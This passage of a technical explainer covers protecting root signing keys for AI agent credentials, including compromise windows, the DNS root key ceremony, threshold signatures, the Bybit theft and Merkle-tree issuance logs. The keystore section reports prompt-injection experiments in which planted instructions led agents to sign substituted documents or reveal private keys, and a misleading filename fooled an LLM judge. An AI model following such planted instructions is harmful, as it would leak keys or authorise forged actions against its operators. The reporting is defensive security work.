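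A timestamp proves only that the credential existed by a certain time. To decide which credentials to keep, the company must also know a date on which the root key was still safe. Microsoft could not have supplied such a date for the key in Storm-0558. DigiNotar could perhaps have used 1 July, when the intruder reached its certificate servers, if its certificates had carried independent timestamps and browsers had checked them.

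Companies have little reason to preserve the validity of old agent tokens that last only 15 minutes. Timestamps are more useful for issuing keys' certificates, which last a year, and for records such as a signed delegation that allowed an agent to pay a supplier last autumn. NIST allows people to keep using a compromised key to verify older signatures if they do so under controlled conditions and understand the risk.

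The alternative is to ignore dates. *Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) proposes a system that decides whether to admit each agent action before it happens. Once a verifier there receives notice that a key is revoked, it rejects everything that depends on the key, regardless of when the owner or the thief signed it. Backdating then gains the thief nothing, but every genuine credential under the key stops working too.

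### The compromise window

The compromise window starts when an attacker can first use a key and ends when verifiers stop accepting what it signs. If the owner has to close it, its length W is the sum of four periods:

W = T(detect) + T(decide) + T(reach) + T(lapse)

After a root key is compromised, it takes time for the owner to notice, to decide on a response, and to get that response to the last verifier. Approvals that verifiers have already given also take time to run out, because many services don't check a credential at every step. They may store a positive result for a few minutes or open a session that lasts for hours.

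Fernandez measures the window from compromise to revocation and calls it an "irrecoverable exposure interval". This end point is slightly too early, because under the protocol's rules a verifier rejects the attacker's tokens only after it observes the revocation, and the service is still exposed until then.

DigiNotar's first rogue certificate was issued on 10 July. Most browser makers had withdrawn their trust in DigiNotar by 3 September, 55 days later, or shortly afterwards. DigiNotar found rogue certificates after nine days, but for most of the remaining 46 days the browser makers, who could have protected users, didn't know about them. The mass interception began 16 days after the discovery. *Operation Black Tulip*, an analysis by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, concluded that immediate reporting and a swift response would have limited the impact considerably.

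Suppose first that a thief copies the key and token of the example company's sub-agent 23 at 10:07. The token expires at 10:15, and the document store keeps each approval for five minutes before it checks again. If the thief passes a check just before 10:15, access lasts until 10:20, 13 minutes after the theft, even if nobody notices it. Manual revocation would be slower. If it took three minutes to raise an alarm, five to decide and five to update the store's list of revoked credentials, the revocation would take effect at 10:20, and a stored approval could last until 10:25.

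Now suppose the thief copies the root key. The company notices after 30 days, about the time between the earliest date Microsoft gave for the Storm-0558 intrusion and the State Department's discovery of it. Managers take a day to decide. Administrators need three days to reach the last verifier and replace its trust anchor, and the payment service lets an approved agent work for eight hours before checking it again. Apart from the 30 days, these periods are assumptions.

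| Period | Stolen sub-agent token | Stolen root key |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Not needed | 30 days |
| Decide | Not needed | 1 day |
| Reach the last verifier | Not needed | 3 days |
| Approvals lapse | 8 minutes left on the token, plus 5 minutes of stored approval | 8 hours |
| Window | 13 minutes | 34 days and 8 hours |

Detection makes up most of the second window. Halving the detection time would shorten the window by 15 days, whereas halving the time the company needs to reach its verifiers would shorten it by a day and a half. Expiry offers no protection, because the thief chooses the expiry dates of the forged credentials and verifiers may keep a trust anchor indefinitely. If the company never notices the compromise, the window never closes, which is why NIST calls undetected compromise the worst form. The window also closes at different times on different machines, so a thief can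 use the last three days to target services that administrators haven't reached yet.

Fernandez states that the protocol can't invalidate actions that finished before a verifier processed the revocation. If a forged agent has already paid a supplier or copied a file, the company has to recover the money or deal with the leak by other means.

Some of the attacker's access can also outlast the root key. In Iran, the attacker may have captured the cookies that kept people signed in to Gmail. Those cookies would still have worked after DigiNotar revoked the Google certificate, and the attacker could have used a person's email to reset their Facebook or Twitter passwords. Prins advised users in Iran to log out and back in, and preferably to change their passwords. Similarly, a forged agent could create a static API key for itself, which would still work after the company had replaced its root,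 until someone found and cancelled the API key.

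## Keeping the root key offline and dividing control of it

A company may not notice for weeks that someone has copied its root key, and it can't take the copy back, so most of the protection has to come before a theft. Keeping the key offline leaves attackers few chances to reach it, and dividing control among several people prevents any one of them from using it alone.

### Degrees of "offline"

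People call a key offline in several different situations. Each row of this table also stops the attacks that the rows above it stop.

| Where the key is | Attacks this stops | Attacks that still work |
|---|---|---|
| In a file on a networked server | None | Copying the file over the network |
| In a hardware security module (HSM) that is always active | Copying the key | Requesting signatures through the connected computer at any hour |
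| In a networked HSM that staff activate only when needed | Requests between sessions | Breaking in beforehand and waiting for the next session |
| In an HSM on an air-gapped computer, which has no network connection | Remote control during a session | Malicious files carried in on a USB stick, and dishonest staff |
| In a switched-off HSM, in a safe that takes several people to open | Use by one dishonest employee | Collusion, flaws in the device, and tricking the signers |

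An active HSM signs whatever the connected computer sends it, as the DigiNotar intruder found. An air gap stops an intruder from watching a session or sending commands, but software infected beforehand can still swap one request for another. A tampered HSM could also leak the key through its signatures. Some signature methods include a random number that the device picks, and a tampered device can hide parts of the key in that number.

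### Why an offline root has to sign rarely

The example company's agents need about 11 new tokens a second, far too many to sign with a key that people must take out of a safe. Even the 200 orchestrator certificates a day would be too much work for an offline key. A 2022 signing session for the root key of the internet's name directory took 14 people six hours, or 84 hours of work in total, according to slides by Ondřej Filip. Holding such a session every day to renew the orchestrators' certificates would take 30,660 hours of work a year, the equivalent of about 17 full-time employees.

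The company could instead sign three months' worth of orchestrator certificates, about 18,000, in one session. But it would have to know three months ahead which orchestrators it would run. And a thief who copied an orchestrator's key and its remaining certificates could use them for up to three months instead of a day.

The company uses the issuing keys for daily work and keeps them in HSMs that stay active and connected, which makes them easier to attack than the root. Keeping the root offline leaves the company with a sound root key to replace an issuing key after an attack, but it doesn't make the issuing keys harder to attack.

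### The ceremony for the DNS root key

The best-documented offline root key belongs to the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that translates names such as example.org into network addresses. Signatures protect the directory's answers from tampering, and they all trace back to this key. An affiliate of the non-profit ICANN operates the key and runs the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA). A separate company, Verisign, holds the key that signs the directory's top-level data from day to day. The root key signs only a short list of keys, including Verisign's, much as the example company's root key certifies its issuing keys.

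IANA keeps the root key in HSMs at two sites, in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California. IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) requires at least seven people to take part before an HSM can sign.

| Role | Needed | What they control |
|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator | 1 | Entry to the safe room, together with the witness, and a guard key that every deposit box needs |
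| Internal witness | 1 | Entry to the safe room, together with the administrator |
| Equipment safe controller | 1 of 2 | The combination of the safe that contains the HSMs |
| Credentials safe controller | 1 of 2 | The combination of the safe that contains the deposit boxes |
| Crypto officers | 3 of 7 | The personal keys to the deposit boxes, where the cards that activate the HSM are |

Each site has its own seven crypto officers, who are volunteers from the technical community with no ties to ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) publicly sets the PIN for every card to 11223344, so the protection comes from the safes and the number of people needed to open them.

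IANA designed these combinations so that the chance of finding a group willing to collude is below one in a million, if 5% of the people are dishonest. The figure is easy to reproduce. The chance that at least three of seven officers are dishonest is 0.38%. If each of the other four roles has two people, the chance that at least one of the two is dishonest is 9.75%. Multiplying these together gives

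0.0038 × 0.0975⁴ ≈ 0.00000034

or about one in 2.9 million. More staff would make the result worse, because any one administrator is enough. With five administrators and five witnesses it would be about one in 550,000. The calculation also assumes that one person's dishonesty says nothing about another's, so it doesn't cover a group that someone recruited or threatened together.

The most recent ceremony, IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026), took place in Culpeper on 12 November to sign Verisign's keys for the first quarter of 2027. According to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023), preparation starts a month or two before each ceremony, when Verisign creates a file listing the public keys for the coming quarter. IANA's staff check with Verisign over a separate channel that they have the right file, and write a script for the ceremony. IANA's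 *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) sets out the main steps.

1. The administrator, the witness and the safe controllers open the safes. The officers unlock their deposit boxes, and the HSM and cards go to the ceremony room.
2. Three officers' cards activate the HSM, one at a time.
3. The administrator loads Verisign's file from portable media. The signing software checks that Verisign holds the matching private keys and looks for a link to the previous quarter's file.
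4. If the software can't establish that link, a Verisign representative whom the participants know reads out the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The participants compare it with their own.
5. The HSM signs, and the administrator copies the result to portable media.
6. The administrator deactivates the HSM, and everything goes back into the safes.

Internal and outside witnesses attest that the participants followed the script. IANA broadcasts the session live and later publishes the annotated script, the logs, a copy of the signing computer's operating system and footage from three cameras. Outsiders can use these to look for departures from the script, although a camera can't show what happens inside the HSM.

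The root key can stay in its safe for the quarter because IANA signs everything in advance at the ceremony. IANA divides the quarter into nine slots of about ten days, each with its own signed list of keys. Each list is valid for 21 days, so consecutive lists overlap, which gives Verisign some slack if one is late. The DNS can work this way because Verisign knows months ahead which few keys it will use.

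In November the participants produced four alternative sets of signatures for the quarter, because the DNS is changing its root key. One set continues the change, one holds it at its current stage and two back out of it. IANA can choose among them without another ceremony.

Copies of the key need the same care. Each site has encrypted backups, and seven other volunteers hold pieces of the key that decrypts them. Any five of them can rebuild the decryption key, and each has to prove once a year that they still have their piece. If IANA loses track of a backup while moving a new key between sites, it must treat that key as compromised and never use it. Staff destroy old devices because they may still contain keys. They destroyed two HSMs at IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) in August.

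### Requirements for web certificates and sign-in tokens

Certificate authorities for the web follow similar rules, which they agree with browser makers in the CA/Browser Forum. Under the forum's *Baseline Requirements*, an authority must follow a script when it creates a root key. It must either record the session on video or have an independent auditor watch it, and the auditor then reports whether staff followed the procedure. The key must be kept in a device certified to a standard such as level 3 of the US government's FIPS 140-3, and several people must control it jointly. The forum's network security requirements also require root systems to be offline or air-gapped.

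A root key may sign only a few kinds of certificate, mainly those of issuing keys, and an authorised person has to give a direct command each time. An authority must also publish a fresh list of revoked issuing certificates at least once a year, so it has to take the root key out of its safe at least that often, even if there is nothing new to certify. These requirements don't bind a company whose private root serves only its own agents, but the company can use them as a checklist.

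A central sign-in server uses its token-signing key all day, so the company can't keep that key offline. NIST's general catalogue of security controls requires organisations to protect such keys from both disclosure and misuse, in proportion to what the tokens give access to. The guidelines that NIST finalised in September 2026 build on that control. An HSM protects the key from disclosure, but to guard against misuse the company also has to limit who can request signatures, what each key may sign and how long verifiers accept each key. Microsoft, whose key Storm-0558 had used, reported in September 2024 that its sign-in systems now create, store and automatically replace token-signing keys in HSMs.

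### Ways to divide control of a key

Threshold control requires any k of n holders to take part before a key can sign. The DNS root's activation cards are the simplest version. The whole key is inside the HSM, which does not sign until it has read three cards. Anyone who finds a flaw in the HSM can bypass the cards.

Secret sharing divides the key itself, using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the secret is the number 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The owner picks a random slope, say 5, and draws the line

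y = 7 + 5x

The shares are the points on the line at x = 1, 2 and 3, where y is 12, 17 and 22. Any two points fix the line, which crosses x = 0 at the secret, 7. With only one point, every secret is still possible. If recovery should take three people, the owner adds a second random number and uses the curve y = s + ax + bx², which takes three points to fix. Real schemes do this arithmetic modulo a large prime, so that anyone with too few shares learns nothing about the secret. The weakness is that the holders have to bring their shares together to sign, and whoever controls the machine where they do so can copy the complete key.

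Threshold signatures avoid this. In the example, the holders of the first two shares recover the secret as 2 × 12 − 17 = 7. This is only multiplication and subtraction, which they can build into the signing itself. In a Schnorr signature, the family that includes the widely used Ed25519, the signer computes

s = r + cx

where x is the private key, r a fresh random number and c a number derived from the message and from r. If x = 2x₁ − x₂, one holder can compute r₁ + 2cx₁ and the other r₂ − cx₂. The sum is a valid signature with r = r₁ + r₂, and neither holder has revealed a share. FROST, an internet specification from 2024, uses this idea with added safeguards against holders who cheat. The holders can also create the key jointly, so that it never exists in one place.

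With multiple separate signatures, each holder has their own complete key, and the verifier accepts a document only if it has signatures from at least k keys on an approved list.

| Method | Where a complete signing key exists | What the verifier checks |
|---|---|---|
| Activation cards | In the HSM, all the time | One ordinary signature |
| Secret sharing | On one machine, whenever the holders combine their shares | One ordinary signature |
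| Threshold signatures | Nowhere, if the holders created the key jointly | One ordinary signature |
| Separate signatures | With each holder, but no single key is enough | At least k signatures from a list of n keys |

A company can introduce threshold signatures without changing its verifiers, because the result looks like any other signature. This also means that a verifier can't tell which key holders took part. Separate signatures show who signed, and they let holders use devices from different makers, so a flaw in one product exposes only some of the keys. But every verifier has to know which signatures are required, and the usual certificate format has room for only one issuer's signature.

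### How The Update Framework separates roles

Control can also be divided by task. The Update Framework (TUF) is a design for distributing software updates safely even if attackers steal some of the keys. It grew out of *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010). TUF gives each of four roles its own keys, and each role can require several signatures.

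| Role | What it signs | Usual place for its keys |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys for every role, and how many of them must sign | Offline, with several holders |
| Targets | The names and hashes of the files that users may install | Offline where possible |
| Snapshot | The current version numbers of the targets lists | Often online |
| Timestamp | A short-lived statement of which snapshot is the newest | Online |

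Before installing a file, a user's computer checks the root's list of keys, then the timestamp, the snapshot, the targets list and finally the file. Someone who breaks into the update server and steals the timestamp key can hide new updates by presenting an old snapshot as the newest, but only until that snapshot expires. The thief can't get a malicious file installed, because that requires the targets keys.

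The frequent signatures therefore come from the keys that can do the least damage. The example company follows this principle only partly, because its issuing keys sign every day and each can create orchestrators for a quarter of the company. To get closer to TUF, the company could require an offline key to approve new orchestrators. The online issuing keys would then only renew certificates for orchestrators on the approved list, and verifiers would have to check that list. The drawback is that anyone starting a new orchestrator would have to wait for approval.

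### What three of five is worth

Suppose the company divides its root key into five shares, any three of which are enough to sign. Each share has a 2% chance of theft in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that thieves get at least three in the same year is

10 × 0.02³ × 0.98² + 5 × 0.02⁴ × 0.98 + 0.02⁵ ≈ 0.000078

or about once in 13,000 years. The company loses the key if fewer than three shares survive, which also means losing three or more of the five. If each share has a 2% yearly chance of loss, that too happens about once in 13,000 years. Other thresholds trade one risk for the other.

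| Shares needed | Thieves get the key once in | The company loses the key once in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 50 years | 50 years |
| 2 of 5 | 260 years | 1.3 million years |
| 3 of 5 | 13,000 years | 13,000 years |
| 4 of 5 | 1.3 million years | 260 years |
| 5 of 5 | 310 million years | 10 years |

These figures assume that the company notices every theft or loss and issues a completely new set of shares each year. If nobody notices and the shares stay the same, a thief can collect them one at a time. Over ten years, each share then has an 18% chance of being stolen, and the chance that thieves have at least three reaches 4.6%, compared with 0.08% if the company replaces the shares every year. New shares can encode the same key, so verifiers don't need to change anything, but the holders have to destroy the old ones. A yearly check that the holders still have their shares, like IANA's, finds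 missing shares but may not reveal that one has been copied.

The weakest assumption is that the holders' shares are compromised independently. If all five holders use the same model of device, run the same software or report to the same manager, one failure can expose every share. Suppose the chance of such a failure is 0.1% a year. Thieves would then get the key about once every 930 years, and the shared failure would account for nearly all of that risk. Adding two more holders with the same equipment would barely reduce it.

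A key can also become unusable if every site that holds it depends on the same product. IANA created a new DNS root key in 2023 but abandoned it because the HSMs had reached the end of their life, according to slides published by NOG.fi, a network operators' group. Having two sites with seven officers at each didn't prevent this, because both sites used the same HSM product. In March 2024 IANA revised its key management policy to cover HSMs from two makers side by side, and it created another key that year.

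### The Bybit theft

Dividing a key protects it from theft, but the people who sign can still approve the wrong thing. Both risks are severe for blockchain wallets, because whoever can sign controls the money and nobody can reverse a completed payment. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a survey of AI agents that sign blockchain payments, describes a move to threshold and multi-party signing so that one stolen key is not enough to authorize a payment.

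The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit kept a large reserve of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, in an offline wallet. The wallet's keys were on separate hardware devices, and a transfer needed several signatures. On 21 February 2025, staff prepared a routine transfer to one of the exchange's everyday wallets. Three signers approved it, the last of them the chief executive, Ben Zhou. They used a website run by another company, Safe, which showed them the transfer they expected, but their devices received a different transaction. It replaced the program controlling the wallet with the thieves' own, and the thieves then took about 400,000 ether, worth around $1.5 billion. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea.

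Sygnia and Verichains, two security firms that Bybit hired, traced the deception to malicious code on Safe's website. The attackers had planted it two days before the theft, after compromising a Safe developer's computer. The code changed transactions only for particular wallets, including Bybit's, and the attackers removed it about two minutes after the theft. They didn't need to extract a key from a signing device. The devices received the real transaction but didn't display it in a form that a person could easily read.

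If three signers check independently and each misses one bad transaction in ten, all three will miss only one in a thousand. The three signers at Bybit relied on the same website, so the second and third approvals added little protection.

Before using a root key, each signer should check the actual bytes awaiting signature, with software and a screen that the others don't share. A certificate for an issuing key is short enough to check this way. Before the ceremony, the company can write down the name, the limits, the expiry date and the hash of the new public key. Each signer then decodes the request on their own device and compares it with that record. A fixed rule can also catch some attacks. The malicious transaction in the Bybit theft had to change the wallet's program, which a transfer of money never needs to do, so software that refused such changes would have blocked it.

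A root ceremony also allows a second check that Bybit didn't have. A signed certificate has no effect until someone takes it out of the room, so the participants can first examine it on a separate computer and destroy it if it is wrong. They should also compare the number of signatures in the HSM's own log with the number in the script, in case the signing computer requested an extra signature and hid the result.

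### Keystores for running agents

An agent can't keep its own key offline, because it signs while it works. Several recent designs instead put the key in a keystore, a protected program or device that signs for the agent without letting it read the key, so that a prompt injection can't make the agent reveal it. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) recounts how, in early 2026, an email got the agent framework OpenClaw to reveal private keys in under five minutes.

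*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operating layer that stands between an agent and everything it uses. This layer holds the agent's private key and gives the agent only a handle, a reference that is useless anywhere else. A companion design, *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), offers three levels of protection for the key. It can be kept in a file that other users of the machine can't open, in the operating system's key store, or in an enclave, a part of the processor that other software can't read. The file is only suitable for testing, since an intruder with full control of the machine can copy it.

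Neither design protects the root key. In both, a central registry signs each agent's identity card, and the security analysis of AgentKernel assumes that nobody has stolen the registry's key. Zou and colleagues call such a theft catastrophic, because the thief could forge a card for any agent. InterSAGE describes the registry signing cards directly with its root key. That key has to be available whenever someone registers an agent or replaces its key, so it is hard to keep on a switched-off device in a safe. Adding issuing keys between the root key and the cards would let the root key stay offline.

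Hiding an agent's key in a keystore also doesn't control what the agent asks the keystore to sign. Sambrook and Sovio tested this with three language models by planting malicious instructions in material the models read. In 108 trials, the key was in a keystore and the instructions told the agent to sign the wrong document. Without further checks, the attack succeeded 18 times. In another 36 trials, the key was in an ordinary file, and the agent revealed it 8 times. With the keystore and all its checks in place, none of the 144 attacks succeeded.

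In the simplest and most reliable check, the operator gives the keystore the hash of the document to sign before the agent reads anything from outside, and the keystore refuses to sign any other document. Comparing hashes should stop every substitution, so the absence of successful attacks with this check is less informative than the results without it. The researchers also tried using a second language model to judge whether each request matched the user's instructions. When the attacker named the substitute file "contract_v2_final_approved.txt", the judge blocked none of 60 attempts. The attack succeeded 44 times with the judge and 45 times without it.

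If the operator can't specify the document in advance, the keystore asks a person for approval. That works for an occasional contract, but people who face constant requests start approving them without looking. Sambrook and Sovio acknowledge this problem and haven't solved it. Their design is for rare, valuable signatures. In the example company, each orchestrator signs a new token every 18 seconds, so nobody could review them all. An orchestrator's keystore could still refuse any token that exceeded the orchestrator's limits.

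| | Offline root | Agent keystore |
|---|---|---|
| Key it protects | The key behind every credential | One agent's key |
| When the key signs | A few times a year, with several people present | Whenever the agent asks and the checks allow it |
| What it prevents | Theft and remote use of the root key | An agent or intruder reading out the agent's key |
| What can still go wrong | The signers approve a bad certificate | A hijacked agent asks for a harmful signature that the checks allow |

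### Delay and human error

The precautions around an offline root key also slow down its owner. In May 2019 the certificate of an issuing key for Firefox add-ons expired because Mozilla had overlooked the date, and browsers around the world disabled their users' add-ons. Mozilla needed a new certificate from its root key, which was in an offline HSM. Eric Rescorla's account for Mozilla, *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage*, describes how an engineer had to drive to the secure site where the HSM was. The team then issued the wrong certificate a few times, and each attempt took an hour or two of testing.

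IANA had similar trouble in February 2020, when a faulty safe lock delayed a DNS ceremony by several days. Two months later the pandemic kept most participants at home, and IANA changed its policy so that it could sign further ahead. The April ceremony produced signatures for three quarters instead of one. Normally, IANA must be able to hold a ceremony with 30 days' notice. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025) refers to emergency procedures for restoring essential operations, including signing, within 48 hours.

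A delay of that length gives a thief more time to use a stolen issuing key. If the example company needs two days to bring its signers together after a theft of issuing key 3, the thief has two more days to impersonate 50 orchestrators, unless the company has another way to make verifiers reject the key. The company can recover faster by certifying a spare issuing key in advance and storing it, switched off, in a second safe. The genuine agents can then get new certificates without waiting for a ceremony, but the company has another powerful key to guard, and the spare doesn't cancel the stolen one.

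People are more likely to make mistakes in a procedure they seldom practise. If the company renews one of its four issuing keys each quarter, it finds a broken HSM or a forgotten safe combination within three months, while the other three issuing keys still have valid certificates. Renewing all four in one annual ceremony would require the same number of root signatures, but such a fault might go unnoticed for twelve months.

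## Logging every credential that is issued

Someone who steals a root key can forge credentials that pass signature checks. The company never issued these forgeries, so its verifiers can detect them by checking credentials against a complete list of what it has issued. An issuance log provides that list. It is an append-only record of every credential issued, stored where the issuer can't change it undetected.

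### Records of credentials and records of actions

Several agent designs already include logs, but these record what agents did. Fernandez's protocol produces a signed record of each decision on whether to admit an action. Nguyen and Husain log every database read or write that their checks allow, with the agent's identifier, the AI model, the time, the tool and a hash of the tool's arguments. Storing a hash instead of the arguments themselves keeps student records out of the log.

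An action log helps investigators trace damage, but it is a poor way to discover that someone has stolen a root key. It lists the thief's actions under whatever name the thief forged, and it doesn't show forged certificates that the thief hasn't used yet.

| Question | Issuance log | Action log |
|---|---|---|
| Are there credentials that nobody approved? | Lists them, if verifiers accept only logged credentials | Shows at most the ones already used |
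| What happened under the name of orchestrator 117? | No answer | Lists the actions |
| Could someone else have used that name? | Shows any second certificate in that name | No answer |
| Did this credential exist before the theft? | Yes, if its entry is older | Only if an agent had used it by then |

The company needs both logs, and a different key should protect each one. Nguyen and Husain sign log entries with the organisation's certificate-signing key. Anyone who stole that key could forge an agent and then write a false history of what the agent did. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge this weakness.

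### What an entry contains

Sub-agent 23's token for reading invoices could have this entry in the log:

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Sub-agent 23, with a hash of its public key | Finding two keys under one name |
| Scope | Read the invoice folder, create no further agents | Finding excessive authority |
| Parent | The current certificate of orchestrator 117 | Tracing the delegation |
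| Issuing key | A hash of orchestrator 117's public key | Finding everything that one stolen key signed |
| Approver | The job order that a named employee submitted | Comparing the entry with a separate record |
| Time of issue | 10:00 | Putting events in order |
| Expiry | 10:15 | Finding unusually long-lived credentials |

The approver field is the most useful for catching forgeries, but only if the company compares it with the job order. A thief can write any employee's name in the field.

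Existing formats cover part of this list. In the registry that Xu specifies, the root service signs a record for each accepted agent. The record must contain at least the agent's identifier, its version, a hash of its description, the domains it may work in, its status and the time. It doesn't have to include the approver or the expiry. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) proposes a web certificate format with a built-in log. Each log entry contains the subject, the issuer, the validity period and a hash of the subject's public key, but not the approver. The hash takes less space than the key, and a website's owner can still spot a forgery by looking for hashes that don't match any of their keys.

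### From a plain file to a Merkle tree

The simplest log is a text file where the issuing software adds a line for each credential. Anyone with write access to the file can delete a line without leaving a trace.

A hash chain makes most changes to a log visible. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so changing one entry alters every later hash. Nguyen and Husain tested their chain by changing an entry's agent, model, time, tool or argument hash and by forging its signature, and verification caught each change. It didn't catch entries deleted from the end, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be. This gap matters because an intruder who has just issued a forged certificate will want to delete the newest entries.

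Proving that a chain contains a particular entry is also inefficient. To connect the day's first entry to the latest hash, a verifier needs a hash for each of the day's other entries. The example company issues 960,000 tokens a day, so at 32 bytes per hash, the proof for the first token would be about 31 megabytes.

A Merkle tree shortens the proof by combining hashes in pairs. Suppose the log has eight entries with hashes h₁ to h₈, and H is the hash function. The log software combines h₁ and h₂ into h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂), does the same for the other pairs, and then keeps combining the results in pairs until one value remains, called the tree head.

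| Level | Values |
|---|---|
| Tree head | h₁₂₃₄₅₆₇₈ |
| Fours | h₁₂₃₄, h₅₆₇₈ |
| Pairs | h₁₂, h₃₄, h₅₆, h₇₈ |
| Entries | h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄, h₅, h₆, h₇, h₈ |

Suppose a verifier trusts the tree head and wants to know whether the log contains the sixth entry. It can compute h₆ from the credential. The agent supplies an inclusion proof, which here consists of h₅, h₇₈ and h₁₂₃₄, and the verifier calculates:

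1. h₅₆ = H(h₅, h₆)
2. h₅₆₇₈ = H(h₅₆, h₇₈)
3. h₁₂₃₄₅₆₇₈ = H(h₁₂₃₄, h₅₆₇₈)

If the result equals the trusted tree head, the entry is in the log. To fake a match, a thief would have to find different inputs that produce the same hash, which nobody knows how to do with a modern hash function. The software also adds one prefix to entries and another to pairs of hashes before hashing them, so that nobody can pass off a pair as an entry.

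A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown. Suppose an auditor saved the tree head, H(h₁₂₃₄, h₅₆), when the log had six entries. Now the log has eight entries, and its operator sends the auditor h₁₂₃₄, h₅₆ and h₇₈. The auditor recomputes the old tree head from the first two hashes and compares it with the saved copy, then computes the new tree head from all three. If both match, the first six entries are still there, unchanged and in the same order. If someone had altered the third entry, h₁₂₃₄ would be different and the operator couldn't reproduce the old tree head.

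Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. A day's 960,000 entries fit into a tree with 20 levels of pairing, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, so a proof needs at most 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. After a year the log would have about 350 million entries, and a proof would need up to 29 hashes, or 928 bytes.

### Outside witnesses

Even if the log is a Merkle tree, an operator, or an intruder on the operator's server, can rebuild the tree without the newest entries and present the shorter version as complete. Only someone who saved the earlier tree head and the number of entries can detect the deletion.

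The operator can also keep two versions of the log. It might send the payment service a tree head that covers a forged certificate and send the company's auditors one that doesn't. Each version is consistent with its own past, so neither recipient sees anything wrong unless they compare tree heads.

Witnesses prevent this. A witness is a program, run by someone other than the log's operator, that stores the size and tree head of the latest version of the log it has checked. When the operator presents a larger log, the witness checks a consistency proof and signs the new tree head if the proof is valid. It does not sign a version that conflicts with one it has already signed. A witness costs little to run because it stores so little data.

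Verifiers must also require signatures from enough witnesses. If a verifier requires signatures from k of n witnesses, two conflicting versions of the log need 2k signatures in total, so at least 2k − n witnesses would have to sign both, which an honest witness never does.

| Signatures required | Witnesses that must cheat for two versions to pass | Witnesses that can be offline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 0 | 2 |
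| 2 of 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 of 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 of 5 | 3 | 1 |

If only one of three witnesses has to sign a tree head, the operator can show each witness a different log, even if all three are honest. Benjamin and colleagues advise anyone who monitors such a log to compare the tree heads from all three.

A witness checks hashes, so it can't tell whether the operator ever shows the entries to anyone. An operator could add a forged certificate, get the new tree head signed and then claim that the server holding the entry's contents was down. A mirror is a witness that also keeps a full copy of the log and signs only after it has received every entry. Mirrors cost more to run, but they leave no entry hidden. Without a mirror, monitors still know the missing entry's number, which is part of the certificate's serial number in the format by Benjamin and colleagues. Verifiers can then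 refuse the certificate even if nobody has seen its contents. DigiNotar had no such numbers for 199 of its rogue certificates.

### Refusing credentials without proof of logging

Someone who has stolen a root key has no reason to log the credentials they forge. They can sign a credential on their own laptop and take it straight to the payment service, so the company could run a perfect log with five honest witnesses and still not see the forgery.

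The log protects against a stolen key only if verifiers refuse any credential that lacks proof of logging. The agent has to present an inclusion proof and a tree head with enough witness signatures. A thief who forges a credential must then either log it, where the company can see it, or present it without proof and have it refused. Google's database of issued tokens offers a similar check, but only to services that can query it. The agent presents an inclusion proof along with the credential, so a partner company can check it without access to the issuer's systems.

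The witnesses' keys must not depend on the root key. If verifiers accepted any witness that the root had certified, a thief with the root key could certify fake witnesses and have them sign a private log. Administrators therefore have to install the witnesses' public keys on each verifier alongside the trust anchor. A thief then needs the root key and the keys of k witnesses to use a forgery without revealing it.

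A logged forgery still works until someone reacts. In the earlier example of the stolen root key, the compromise window lasted 34 days and 8 hours, and detection took 30 days of that. If every verifier requires proof of logging and a program checks new entries hourly, detection takes at most an hour after the thief logs the first forgery. The other periods don't change, so the forgery could still work for up to 4 days and 9 hours, which is more than enough time for the thief to pay themselves.

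### Certificate Transparency and Merkle Tree Certificates

Certificate Transparency (CT) applies this rule to websites. Google engineers began developing it after the DigiNotar break-in. Before issuing a certificate, the certificate authority sends a preliminary version to several public logs run by independent parties. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a fixed time, currently at most 24 hours. The authority puts the timestamps into the final certificate. Chrome has required them for all newly issued certificates since 2018 and Firefox on desktop since 2025. Chrome requires timestamps from two logs for certificates valid for up to 180 days and from three for those valid for longer.

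Under CT, the attacker in Iran would have had to submit the rogue Google certificate to public logs, which Google could search, before using it against an up-to-date browser. A signed timestamp is weaker than an inclusion proof because a dishonest log operator can issue one and never add the certificate to the log. Requiring timestamps from several logs reduces that risk. The permitted delay in publishing entries is also too long for agents, since a 15-minute token could expire almost a day before its entry appeared.

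Merkle Tree Certificates reverse the order, so that the authority logs first and the certificate is put together from the result.

1. The authority checks the request and adds an entry to its own log.
2. It signs the new tree head and the parts of the tree that contain the latest batch of entries.
3. Witnesses or mirrors check that the log has only grown, and add their signatures.
4. The authority builds each certificate from its entry, an inclusion proof and the signatures.

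The authority now signs a tree of logged certificates instead of signing each certificate separately. That signature and an inclusion proof are enough to show that the authority certified an entry, so it can't later deny having issued a certificate that it logged.

The main reason for the change is that signatures able to withstand quantum computers are large. An ML-DSA-44 signature takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common signature today. In a shorter kind of Merkle Tree Certificate, the browser receives trusted tree heads in advance through its update service, and the certificate contains only the proof. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that this proof would take 736 bytes for a large authority that publishes such a tree head every hour.

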